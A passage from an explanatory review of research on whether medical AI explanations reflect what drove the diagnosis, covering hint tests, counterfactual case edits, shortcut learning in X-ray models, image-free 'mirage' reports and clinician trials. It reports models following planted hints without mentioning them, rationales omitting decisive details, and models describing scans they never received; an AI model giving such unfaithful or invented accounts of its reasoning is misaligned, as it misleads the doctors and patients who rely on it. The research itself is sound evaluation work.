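The team counted mentions by searching for the new word, which gave the 72.9% figure. Using a language model to judge the meaning instead gave 74.3%. The figure varied between models, from 25.6% for Meditron-7B to 95.9% for BioMistral-7B, both medical models. It excludes the three closed models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) because the team stored only their answers.

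An explanation can sometimes leave out a new detail for good reason, as when a doctor doesn't mention a patient's age because it makes no difference to the diagnosis. Many of the edits also made poor clinical sense. For example, an edit could change a 40-year-old into a 5-year-old and leave the rest of the case the same. One clinician judged 54.8% of the edits valid, and the other 36.5%.

The 16.6% is smaller but more troubling, because those rationales left out a detail that had apparently changed the answer. When an edit changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention the new detail about 85% of the time (16.6 out of 19.5). Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with medicine, though. Xu and colleagues also added irrelevant sentences, such as a note that the patient drinks three cups of coffee a day. All nine of the open models without special reasoning training changed their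 answers more often after an irrelevant sentence than after a reversal of severity.

Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative" partly because editing it changed accuracy by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not generally help either. The nine open models had a median accuracy 0.4 points lower with it than when they answered directly. But accuracy can stay level while individual answers change in both directions, and cutting the reasoning short changed 30% of Mistral-7B's answers. The models also depended heavily on the case itself, since deleting one sentence from the question changed between 33% and 72% of answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that "decorative" is a weaker charge than "unfaithful", because it means that the reasoning did not drive the answer, which is possible even if the reasoning misleads nobody.

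An unchanged answer is more informative when the edit should have changed the diagnosis. For *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases, replacing the deciding evidence in the second case with evidence for another disease. Of the pairs whose first case the model diagnosed correctly, GPT-5 repeated that diagnosis for the second case in 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43%. In more than a third of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning did not mention the key symptom. In the rest, it mentioned the symptom but either explained it away or did not consider it enough.

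These errors fit the shortcut explanation better than Bolla's deletions do, because redundancy cannot explain why a model keeps a diagnosis after the deciding evidence has been changed to point against it. However, the team chose unusually hard cases, in which two diseases were almost equally likely, and even GPT-5 got only 54% of the original cases right. A language model wrote the edits, but four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1%.

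Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) tested models on *MamaBench*, which has 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy, birth and childhood illness, all written by clinicians. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each got about 26% of the edited cases wrong after getting the original right. These newer models did better than GPT-5 on Chen, Zhu and colleagues' test, but the cases differ too much to show progress. The 26% also includes any wrong answer to the edited case, whereas Chen, Zhu and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the old diagnosis. Adewuyi and colleagues scored only the diagnoses, so their results show how often the models missed decisive evidence but not what the rationales claimed.

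### Misleading hints

Afolabi and colleagues also added a hint to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When that option was wrong, GPT-5 chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Their accuracy fell from around 90% to 26%, 20% and 13%, respectively.

GPT-5 and Gemini never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned 51 of the 100 wrong hints, but it followed about 80% of both the ones it mentioned and the ones it didn't. It mentioned none of the correct hints, even though these changed 11 of its answers. In the thirty-model rerun described earlier, models also tended to mention wrong hints more often than correct ones.

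The design probably exaggerates both problems. Telling a model that an option is correct works partly as an instruction, and developers train these models to follow instructions. The prompt allowed only two to four sentences of explanation, and the team's word search could miss indirect mentions of the hint. Still, a doctor reading GPT-5's explanation for one of these wrong answers would have found clinical reasons and no sign of the hint. A referral letter that already names a diagnosis could have a similar effect.

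Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three worked examples in which the answer was always B, then asked a question with a different correct option. The examples had almost no effect, and the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Turpin and colleagues had found a much larger effect in 2023, so newer models may resist this bias better, or the medical questions may have been too easy for it to matter. In contrast, Xu and colleagues report that shuffling the options cut the older GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 77% to 39%. A drop this large needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

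*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions with seven kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, a supposed clinical guideline and a reminder of the model's own earlier answer. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, acknowledged up to 84% of the hints it followed, while GPT-4o acknowledged only 20% to 30%. The average acknowledgement rate fell below 10% for the reminder and for hints hidden in the structure of the question. Guideline hints did the least damage.

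The published formula does not match these numbers. It divides by all the questions, including those where the model ignored the hint. To score 84% on that formula, QwQ-32B would have to follow at least 84% of the hints, but Ji and colleagues report that it resisted hints better than average. They probably counted only the answers that a hint changed, as other hint studies do.

### How doctors and lay people rated the answers

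Afolabi and colleagues also asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the three models' replies to 30 health questions from an online forum. On a five-point scale for medical accuracy, the physicians gave 4.03 to GPT-5, 3.65 to Claude and 3.49 to Gemini. They also rated GPT-5's replies the most complete and the least likely to cause harm.

The lay raters trusted all three models about equally, with scores between 3.83 and 3.98. They found Gemini the easiest to understand and GPT-5 the hardest, while the physicians rated GPT-5 the most accurate and Gemini the least. The GPT-5 replies that physicians rated more accurate also tended to be harder for lay raters to understand (a correlation of −0.37). Trust rose with accuracy for Gemini's replies but not for the other two models' replies.

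The groups were small, the lay raters averaged about 25 years old, and agreement within each group was only moderate. The ratings also measure how good the replies looked, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

### Prompting and medical training

Researchers have tried to make medical rationales more faithful by changing the prompt, with little success so far. *Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely the importance an explanation gave each concept matched that concept's actual effect on the answer. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 no relation. On MedQA, asking GPT-4.1-mini to answer first and explain afterwards lowered its score from 0.169 to 0.063. The same change raised a small Llama model's score from 0.286 to 0.418. Adding worked examples to the prompt also helped some models and hurt others.

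The test used only 20 medical questions, and nearly all the confidence intervals included zero, so it cannot show which prompt is best. McMillan and colleagues did find that Llama models scored higher with instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests. The score rose from 0.084 to 0.217 for the larger model and from 0.019 to 0.286 for the smaller one. The researchers caution that the trained models may simply write clearer answers that are easier to score. More accurate models also scored lower, as in Bolla's study, but three models and 20 questions provide only weak evidence of a pattern.

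Xu and colleagues told two models that their final answer must follow from the reasoning they had written. The instruction barely changed their scores on a measure that rewards a model for changing its answer after meaningful edits and keeping it after harmless ones. The scores stayed close to 0.5, the level expected by chance. The measure has a flaw, though, because most of the meaningful edits did not call for a new answer.

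Further training on medical text has not clearly helped either. Xu's four medical models and five general models both averaged 0.52 on the same score, and the medical models were less accurate. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B allows a closer comparison because it is Llama-3.1-8B with further training to reason about medicine. By the word search, it did worse than Llama, with both its reasoning and its answer failing to respond to 79.5% of edits, against 71.9% for Llama. By the language-model judge, it did better, at 70.9% against 77.7%, so the apparent effect of medical training depends on how the researchers count.

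The other studies also give no good reason to expect more faithful rationales from medical models than from general ones. In Bolla's test, deleting a cited concept changed the answer 23% of the time for MedGemma-27B and 28% for OpenBioLLM-8B, the two medical models, compared with 13% to 33% for the general models. Ji and colleagues found that a larger version of HuatuoGPT-o1 was almost as accurate as GPT-4o but did poorly on their combined measure of resisting and disclosing hints. In the *MedEinst* pairs, MedGemma-27B kept the old diagnosis 54% of the time, and Baichuan-M2-32B, another medical model, did so 66% of the time.

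### What exam questions leave out

Many of the models in these studies, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, have been replaced by newer versions. Most of the open models in Xu's study are small and build on systems from 2023 and 2024. The newest models covered here are GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the July 2026 test of maternal and child health cases, and developers have since released stronger ones. The older figures are a poor guide to how often current models leave things out, although the weaknesses of the tests apply to any model.

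Exam questions are also a poor substitute for patients. They present the relevant findings and list the possible answers, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, often before any diagnosis stands out. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews how researchers measure these skills. It cites work in which a leading model's success on exam questions only weakly predicted its success on real cases, and in which models changed rank when researchers tested them on health records instead. In another study it describes, 21 models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at the early stage, when a doctor should keep several possibilities open.

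Clinicians also express doubt in real notes. Jiang and colleagues describe a test on 1,200 clinical documents in which models preserved the original level of diagnostic uncertainty less than half the time. In some cases, the models turned a possible finding into a definite one. A multiple-choice answer cannot reveal this problem because the model has to choose one option.

Faithfulness has the weakest coverage of the six aspects of clinical reasoning in the review by Jiang and colleagues. They identified only one medical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that removed cited evidence to see whether the answer changed. The review does not include the studies by Xu and Bolla, which appeared shortly before its final revision. Like Afolabi's study, those used exam questions, and none of the three tested explanations based on a long patient record, in which a later entry may correct an earlier one.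 A tester would have to remove every copy of a finding, which would be harder in such a record because the same finding may appear in the referral letter, the admission note and the discharge summary.

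## How can a convincing diagnosis rest on a spurious correlation?

Medical images contain many features that predict a disease without being signs of it, such as tubes, printed labels and the position of the patient. A model trained only to give the right answer can use any of them. If it also writes a report, it can describe the actual signs of the disease even when its diagnosis depends on one of these other features.

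In an invented example, a hospital wants a model to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). In this condition, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and the edge of the lung appears on an X-ray as a thin line, the pleural line. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The hospital collects 1,000 training X-rays, half of which show a collapsed lung.

| | Drain visible | No drain | Total |
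|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| No collapsed lung | 25 | 475 | 500 |

A model that learned only to detect drains would get 450 + 475 = 925 of the 1,000 X-rays right, an accuracy of 92.5%. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors, whether the model does so by detecting signs of the disease or signs of its treatment. A drain is a bright tube with sharp edges, while a pleural line can be very faint, so the drain is probably easier to learn. Once the model has learned to detect drains, only the 75 X-rays it still gets wrong push it much toward learning the line. New X-rays from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because they would contain drains in about the same proportions.

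The hospital then uses the model on 100 patients with untreated collapsed lungs. Five of them have a drain for another reason, such as fluid around the lung. The model detects the collapsed lung in those five and misses it in the other 95, who still need treatment. It found 90% of the collapsed lungs in the training data and now finds 5%.

Suppose the model has also learned to write reports by imitating radiologists. For a patient with a collapsed lung and a drain, it writes that a pleural line is visible near the top of the right lung, with no lung tissue beyond it. A radiologist finds the line and agrees. But the model would have given the same diagnosis without the line, just as it would have without the haze in the pneumonia case. A tester could expose this by editing the drain out of the image and leaving the line.

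For one of the 95 missed patients, the same model might write that the lungs are fully expanded with no pleural line. A radiologist could catch this error by finding the line. But the earlier reports, all correct and well argued, would have given the radiologist no reason to distrust this one.

### Documented shortcuts

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a real model with much the same problem. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes on a public set of chest X-rays and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain.

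The team measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random X-ray with the disease higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. The AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without one.

This gap does not prove that the model relied on drains. Doctors often leave a small collapse to heal without one, so the cases without drains may be harder to see. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two public datasets when the researchers excluded images with drains, but that result has the same weakness.

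A model can also use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut to a diagnosis. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for predicting pneumonia.

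A model trained on X-rays from both of these hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two. But when the team calculated the score for each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital could not help, it was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The model scored 0.815 in Indiana, but that figure is imprecise because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases.

The model could easily have detected which hospital an X-ray came from. A second network, trained to identify an X-ray's source, was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals. Zech and colleagues used heat maps to find which parts of the image revealed the hospital, and identified the labels marking the patient's left or right side as an influential feature. They also built training sets in which pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. Models trained on these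 sets did better than a model trained on equal rates when tested on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but not when tested on X-rays from Indiana.

Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the risk. A preprint of *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) points out that one scanner may serve intensive care and another outpatients, who are much less ill. The scanner marking in the invented pneumonia case is a shortcut of this kind.

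Sometimes the misleading pattern is a real fact about patients. Caruana and colleagues (2015) trained models to predict which people with pneumonia were likely to die, and in their data, patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. This was because doctors knew these patients were in danger and gave them intensive care early, not because asthma protects against pneumonia. A model that learned the pattern and then helped decide who could go home would have sent away people who needed that care. The team could see the problem because their model displayed the effect of each factor in a form that doctors could read, whereas a neural network might have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

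During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams built models to detect the disease from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) investigated whether these models' high scores came from shortcuts. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) summarises what appears to be an early version of their work, in which high-scoring systems often used shortcuts. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* gives two examples of shortcuts, the patient's position in COVID-19 detection and pen marks in photographs of skin lesions.

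### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

The COVID-19 researchers already suspected that there were shortcuts when they used explanation methods to find them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether such methods would help someone who had no such suspicion. They deliberately built faulty models. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to judge bone age. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays moved more than 85% of them into the pre-puberty group. Other faulty models relied on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

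The team tried three kinds of explanation. Heat maps highlight the parts of an image that affected the answer. Concept scores estimate how much the answer depends on a feature the user names. The third kind lists the training images that most influenced the answer.

Heat maps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image. But an engineer who didn't know about the tag might look only at X-rays without one, and on those the maps did not reveal the fault. The maps also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it, so a highlighted tag was not reliable evidence of a shortcut. Concept scores could detect the tag and the stripes, but only if the user thought to test for them. Neither method reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

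Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. Only some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings for the faulty model.

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
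| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but the only group that clearly rejected the faulty model had been both warned and shown concept scores. The list of training images did not help people tell the models apart, since unwarned participants who saw it also gave the sound model a 3. The participants were not radiologists judging X-rays, so their ratings are only a rough guide to what would happen in a hospital.

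*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure how well explanations detect unknown shortcuts, and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about some explanation methods. But the radiologist in Oakden-Rayner's study found the drain problem by looking through the model's errors, without using any explanation method. A simple program that sorted the X-rays into groups also found it. Drains were visible in 17% of the collapsed lungs in the group with the most errors, compared with 84% in the group with the fewest.

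A written rationale is likely to be less useful than a heat map for finding a shortcut. Software calculates a heat map from the model's computations, but a sentence about a pleural line may have no connection to them.

### Describing images that are not there

Vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, can write a detailed report even when they have no image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture was visible in an X-ray, but attached no image. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the prompts included extra instructions that testers commonly use, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

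The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any image. The model sometimes found nothing wrong or said that no image was attached, but overall it more often diagnosed a disease. Some of these diagnoses, such as heart attacks and melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), would call for urgent action.

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six standard tests with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images. The team also trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model tested and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

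The accuracy figures largely reflect weak tests and are little evidence of how models behave when a doctor gives them a real scan. The small model had learned patterns in how the ReXVQA questions were written, which would be no use with a patient. The 70% to 80% figure also includes lucky guesses. One of the six tests consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 75% with images and guessed at random without them would keep 50 ÷ 75 = 67% of its accuracy.

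Random guessing does not fully explain how models score without images, though. On a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and about 44% without them. If 20 points of each score came from chance, the model kept more than half of its remaining points without the images. Some of this may be legitimate, since a good doctor could also make a sensible guess from a question that describes the patient's history.

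Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) also lend the reply some support in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* They tested four small models after replacing images with similar but wrong ones. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical tests, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. The models can therefore use images, but either the medical tests rarely require it or the models understand medical images poorly.

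Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning up the tests by removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three tests, but the method is crude because it also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, so the method would discard almost half of a test even if every question required the image. It also keeps only the questions that every model got wrong without the image, which may be why GPT-5.1 then scored 15.4% on the microscopy test, below chance. Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models involved, and they do not claim that models never use images.

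The reply is much weaker as a defence of the rationales. A model that works out the diagnosis from the patient's history should give the history as its reason. Instead, the models in this study often described an image that would support the answer, and these descriptions looked no different from those they wrote about real images. If an upload failed and the software passed on only the question, a doctor could receive a normal-looking report on a scan that the model never had.

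In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with blank ones and saw the same behaviour. In one case, GPT-5-mini correctly diagnosed a complete heart block, a failure of the heart's electrical signals, and supported the diagnosis with details of a heart tracing it had not been shown.

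Without the images, accuracy fell by 27.9 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 2.4 to 8.5 points for the other three models. Felizzi and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4o relied more on the images. But they also report that GPT-4o lost points largely because it refused to answer when it had no image. Refusing was correct, and it does not show how GPT-4o uses an image when it has one.

### Changing the image

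A better test replaces the image with a different one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and then swapped in another patient's X-ray. In one version the correct answer for the new X-ray was the opposite, and in the other it was the same. A model that reads X-rays well should change nearly all of its originally correct answers in the first version and almost none in the second.

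| Model | Correct answers that changed: opposite finding | Correct answers that changed: same finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

The first three models used the image, but when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer, they still repeated about half of the answers they had originally gotten right. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered Yes to every question.

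Ordinary accuracy would have hidden much of this. A language model given only the questions scored 55.3%, ahead of Mistral and LLaVA-Med. It scored 91.8% on a set of questions where the finding was always present, and a model that always said Yes would have scored 100%. On the questions that required the X-ray, the best vision-language model beat the text-only model by 10.4 percentage points on a measure that gives no credit for always answering the same way. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, where the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

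A model can pass the swap test and still rely on a shortcut. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that X-rays with and without a finding may also differ in the devices they show or in how staff took them. The drain detector in the invented example would do very well on the test. Its correct Yes answers would change 95% of the time, because 95% of the X-rays without a collapsed lung have no drain, and its correct No answers would change 90% of the time, because 90% of the X-rays with a collapsed lung have a drain.

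The researchers therefore also covered the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of the correct answers of the three models that used the image. When the same team covered the marked area for two radiologists, 38.4% of one's correct answers changed and only 13.3% of the other's. A model that kept its answer may still have used relevant parts of the image, because many findings leave traces outside the marked area, and one of the radiologists judged only half of the marked areas to be accurate. High confidence was also not a sign that an answer depended on the marked area, since the models were slightly less confident, on average, in the correct answers that did.

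Lotfinia and colleagues tested answers but not explanations. Kale and Bajwa (2026) examined both in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*. They asked small open models whether each of 864 X-rays showed a collapsed lung, and half did. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B answered No to every one. MedGemma-4B found 38% of the collapsed lungs and Lingshu-7B found 67%.

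The explanations from the two failing models sounded like competent radiology. For one X-ray of a collapsed lung, Qwen explained that the condition would leave a clear space between the lung and the chest wall, and said the image showed none. HuatuoGPT described well-expanded lungs and said the middle of the chest had not shifted to one side. Since both models said No whatever the X-ray showed, they cannot have based their answers on these observations. The prompt also told them to answer first and explain afterwards.

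Kale and Bajwa ruled out several simpler causes. Changing the prompt or using sharper images did not solve the problem, and a version of Qwen ten times as large found only 4% of the collapsed lungs. In a second dataset, where radiologists had outlined each collapse, the two models again found none of 432 collapsed lungs, not even the 144 largest. Yet a probe could detect the collapsed lungs from the models' internal states, so some of the information had reached the models, although a probe cannot show whether they used it.

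Other models also make visual claims that seem to have little to do with their answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 medical questions, first with the right image and then with a random one from the same test. Between 38% and 43% of the responses described something in the image but reached the same answer with the wrong image. These figures overstate the problem, because two different images can call for the same answer. More worryingly, further training on medical images, with a reward only for correct answers, raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8% but reduced the share of answers that changed with the image from 48.2% to 39.8%. The gain in accuracy could be due to chance, since there were only 100 questions from each of four tests.

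### Changing the written reasoning

A model might ignore much of the image and still rely on its own written reasoning. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tested this with two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. They changed one clinical detail in a model's reasoning, such as "enlarged" to "normal", and checked whether the answer changed to match. They gave the edited text to each model in two ways.

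| How the model received the edited reasoning | LLaVA-Med followed it | MedGemma followed it |
|---|---|---|
| As outside evidence in the prompt | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| As if the model had just written it | 73.5% | 61.6% |

Harmless rewording changed at most 3.3% of the answers, so the models were responding to the clinical content. This is evidence that medical reasoning does affect the answers. It also suggests that a test will underestimate this effect if it presents the edited text as someone else's.

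The models were worst at following changes between left and right. When the text was presented as their own, LLaVA-Med followed 17.2% of these changes and MedGemma 47.4%, compared with 86.0% and 74.3% for changes to whether a finding was present. Bhowal and colleagues note that confusing the two sides can lead to treatment on the wrong part of the body. However, the left-right figures come from only 29 and 38 questions, and a change in whether a finding is present is easy to follow when the question asks exactly that.

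Bhowal and colleagues conclude that the reasoning a reader sees is what produced the answer. But their test begins after the model has written its reasoning, so it cannot show where the reasoning came from. A drain could influence the diagnosis through the text, as the postcode did in the bail case. The drain detector might write "there is a pleural line" because it detected a drain, and then diagnose a collapsed lung because of that sentence. LLaVA-Med may be a real example. It gave the same answer whatever the X-ray showed in Lotfinia's audit, but its answers usually followed its text in Bhowal's test.

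Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, instead changed the inputs six models received before reasoning about chest X-rays. According to Bhowal and colleagues, the changes included a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer and a box drawn on the image. Text changes affected the explanations more than image changes did. Closed models scored 25.0% for correctly attributing their answers to what had influenced them, compared with 1.4% for open models, although some open models answered just as accurately.

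Moll and colleagues also found that a model could acknowledge a planted cue and still give an explanation with little basis in the image. Passing a hint test therefore gives little assurance about the rest of a medical explanation. An automated judge produced the scores, which agreed well with radiologists' judgments of attribution, moderately with those of clinical accuracy, and hardly at all with those of whether the tone was suitably confident.

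### Race, sex and income

Shortcuts can also make a model less accurate for some groups of patients than for others, and the rationale may not reveal this. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) investigated why models detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other. Drains were not equally common in men and women. The difference in performance was clear when the researchers did not adjust for drains (p < 0.001), but it was no longer statistically significant when they balanced the data so that drains could not favour either sex (p > 0.1). They conclude that the drain shortcut caused a large part of the gap.

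Suppose in the invented hospital, 95% of the men with a collapsed lung had a drain, but only 85% of the women. The drain detector would find 95% of the men's collapsed lungs and 85% of the women's. It would not use the patient's sex, so even a completely faithful rationale would not mention sex. The hospital would discover the gap only by comparing results for men and women.

Models may also be able to use race directly. Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found that image models could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists cannot reliably do. A model could therefore use race as a shortcut even when it is not in the record, although the study does not show that any particular diagnosis depended on race.

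Lotfinia and colleagues found some differences between patient groups in how models used the image. Covering the marked area changed 36.7% of Gemma's correct answers for women and 25.4% for men. Replacing the X-ray with one that called for the opposite answer changed 61.2% of its correct answers for patients under 50 and 48.3% for those aged 70 or over. But these groups may also have had different diseases, and most of the other comparisons by sex showed no significant difference.

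There is less evidence about what the rationales leave out. Xu and colleagues changed details in medical questions, including the patient's age, sex, symptoms and severity. The reasoning usually failed to mention the new detail even when the answer changed, but the overall figures combine all these edits, so they do not show how often sex alone altered an answer. Turpin and colleagues found that stereotypes about race influenced answers without appearing in the explanations, but their stories were about drug deals, not patients.

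A direct test would give a model the same case several times, changing only the patient's stated race, sex or income, and compare the diagnoses and reasons. The tester would need to repeat the unchanged case as a control. Doctors would have to decide which changes in the model's answers were justified, because sex and age can be real evidence about a disease. Income is easier to judge, since it should rarely affect what an X-ray shows, but none of the imaging experiments described here varied it.

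## Does reading the explanation help people catch a wrong diagnosis?

Reading the explanation usually doesn't help people catch a wrong diagnosis. In most experiments, an explanation makes people agree with an AI system more often, whether the system is right or wrong. Their accuracy therefore rises when the advice is right and falls when it is wrong. Doctors sometimes resist wrong advice better than lay people do, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

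Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. To test whether explanations increase or reduce it, researchers have to compare people who see the AI's answer and an explanation with people who see only the answer. Comparing the first group with people who had no AI help would mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of the answer, which changes many people's minds on its own.

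### Heat maps that revealed a bad reason

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would help clinicians notice that a model was biased. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

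The first two cases came without AI help. Six more came with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the participants also saw a heat map with each prediction. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the starting level of 73.0%.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
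| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, which was not a statistically significant difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the maps may have helped a lot or not at all.

One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team trained this model to predict age, then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour told MDedge, in *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, that the team meant these flaws to be obvious and expected participants to notice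 them.

In this respect the heat maps were fairly faithful, since they highlighted the bad reason. But a patch of colour over the collarbone is much less explicit than a written reason, because the clinician has to know what the colour means and then infer that the model is judging by age. A sentence such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient is over 80" might have worked better, though the trial did not test one. The participants were also fairly young (median age 34) and answered a web survey, away from their patients. Radiologists might have understood the maps better.

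Heat maps add little in other trials too. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

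### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Written explanations did better in a trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and every group diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group had no AI help. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

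| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Some figures are ranges because the team reported results separately for cases with correct and incorrect explanations. For the list, accuracy and follow rates refer to the diagnosis listed first. Only the chain-of-thought group did significantly better than the group without AI.

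Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help radiologists recognise the model's errors. The last column supports this only when those reasons are compared with the lists. Compared with radiologists who read little or no explanation, those who read a chain of thought accepted correct diagnoses more often but followed wrong ones about as often, so the reasoning did not visibly help them catch mistakes.

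GPT-4 also got one more case right out of 20 when it wrote a chain of thought than when it used the brief format, which could account for up to about 5 of the 7.2 points separating those two groups. The team tried to remove this advantage in two ways, one of which was a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. After that adjustment, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high in the chain-of-thought group as in the brief-format group.

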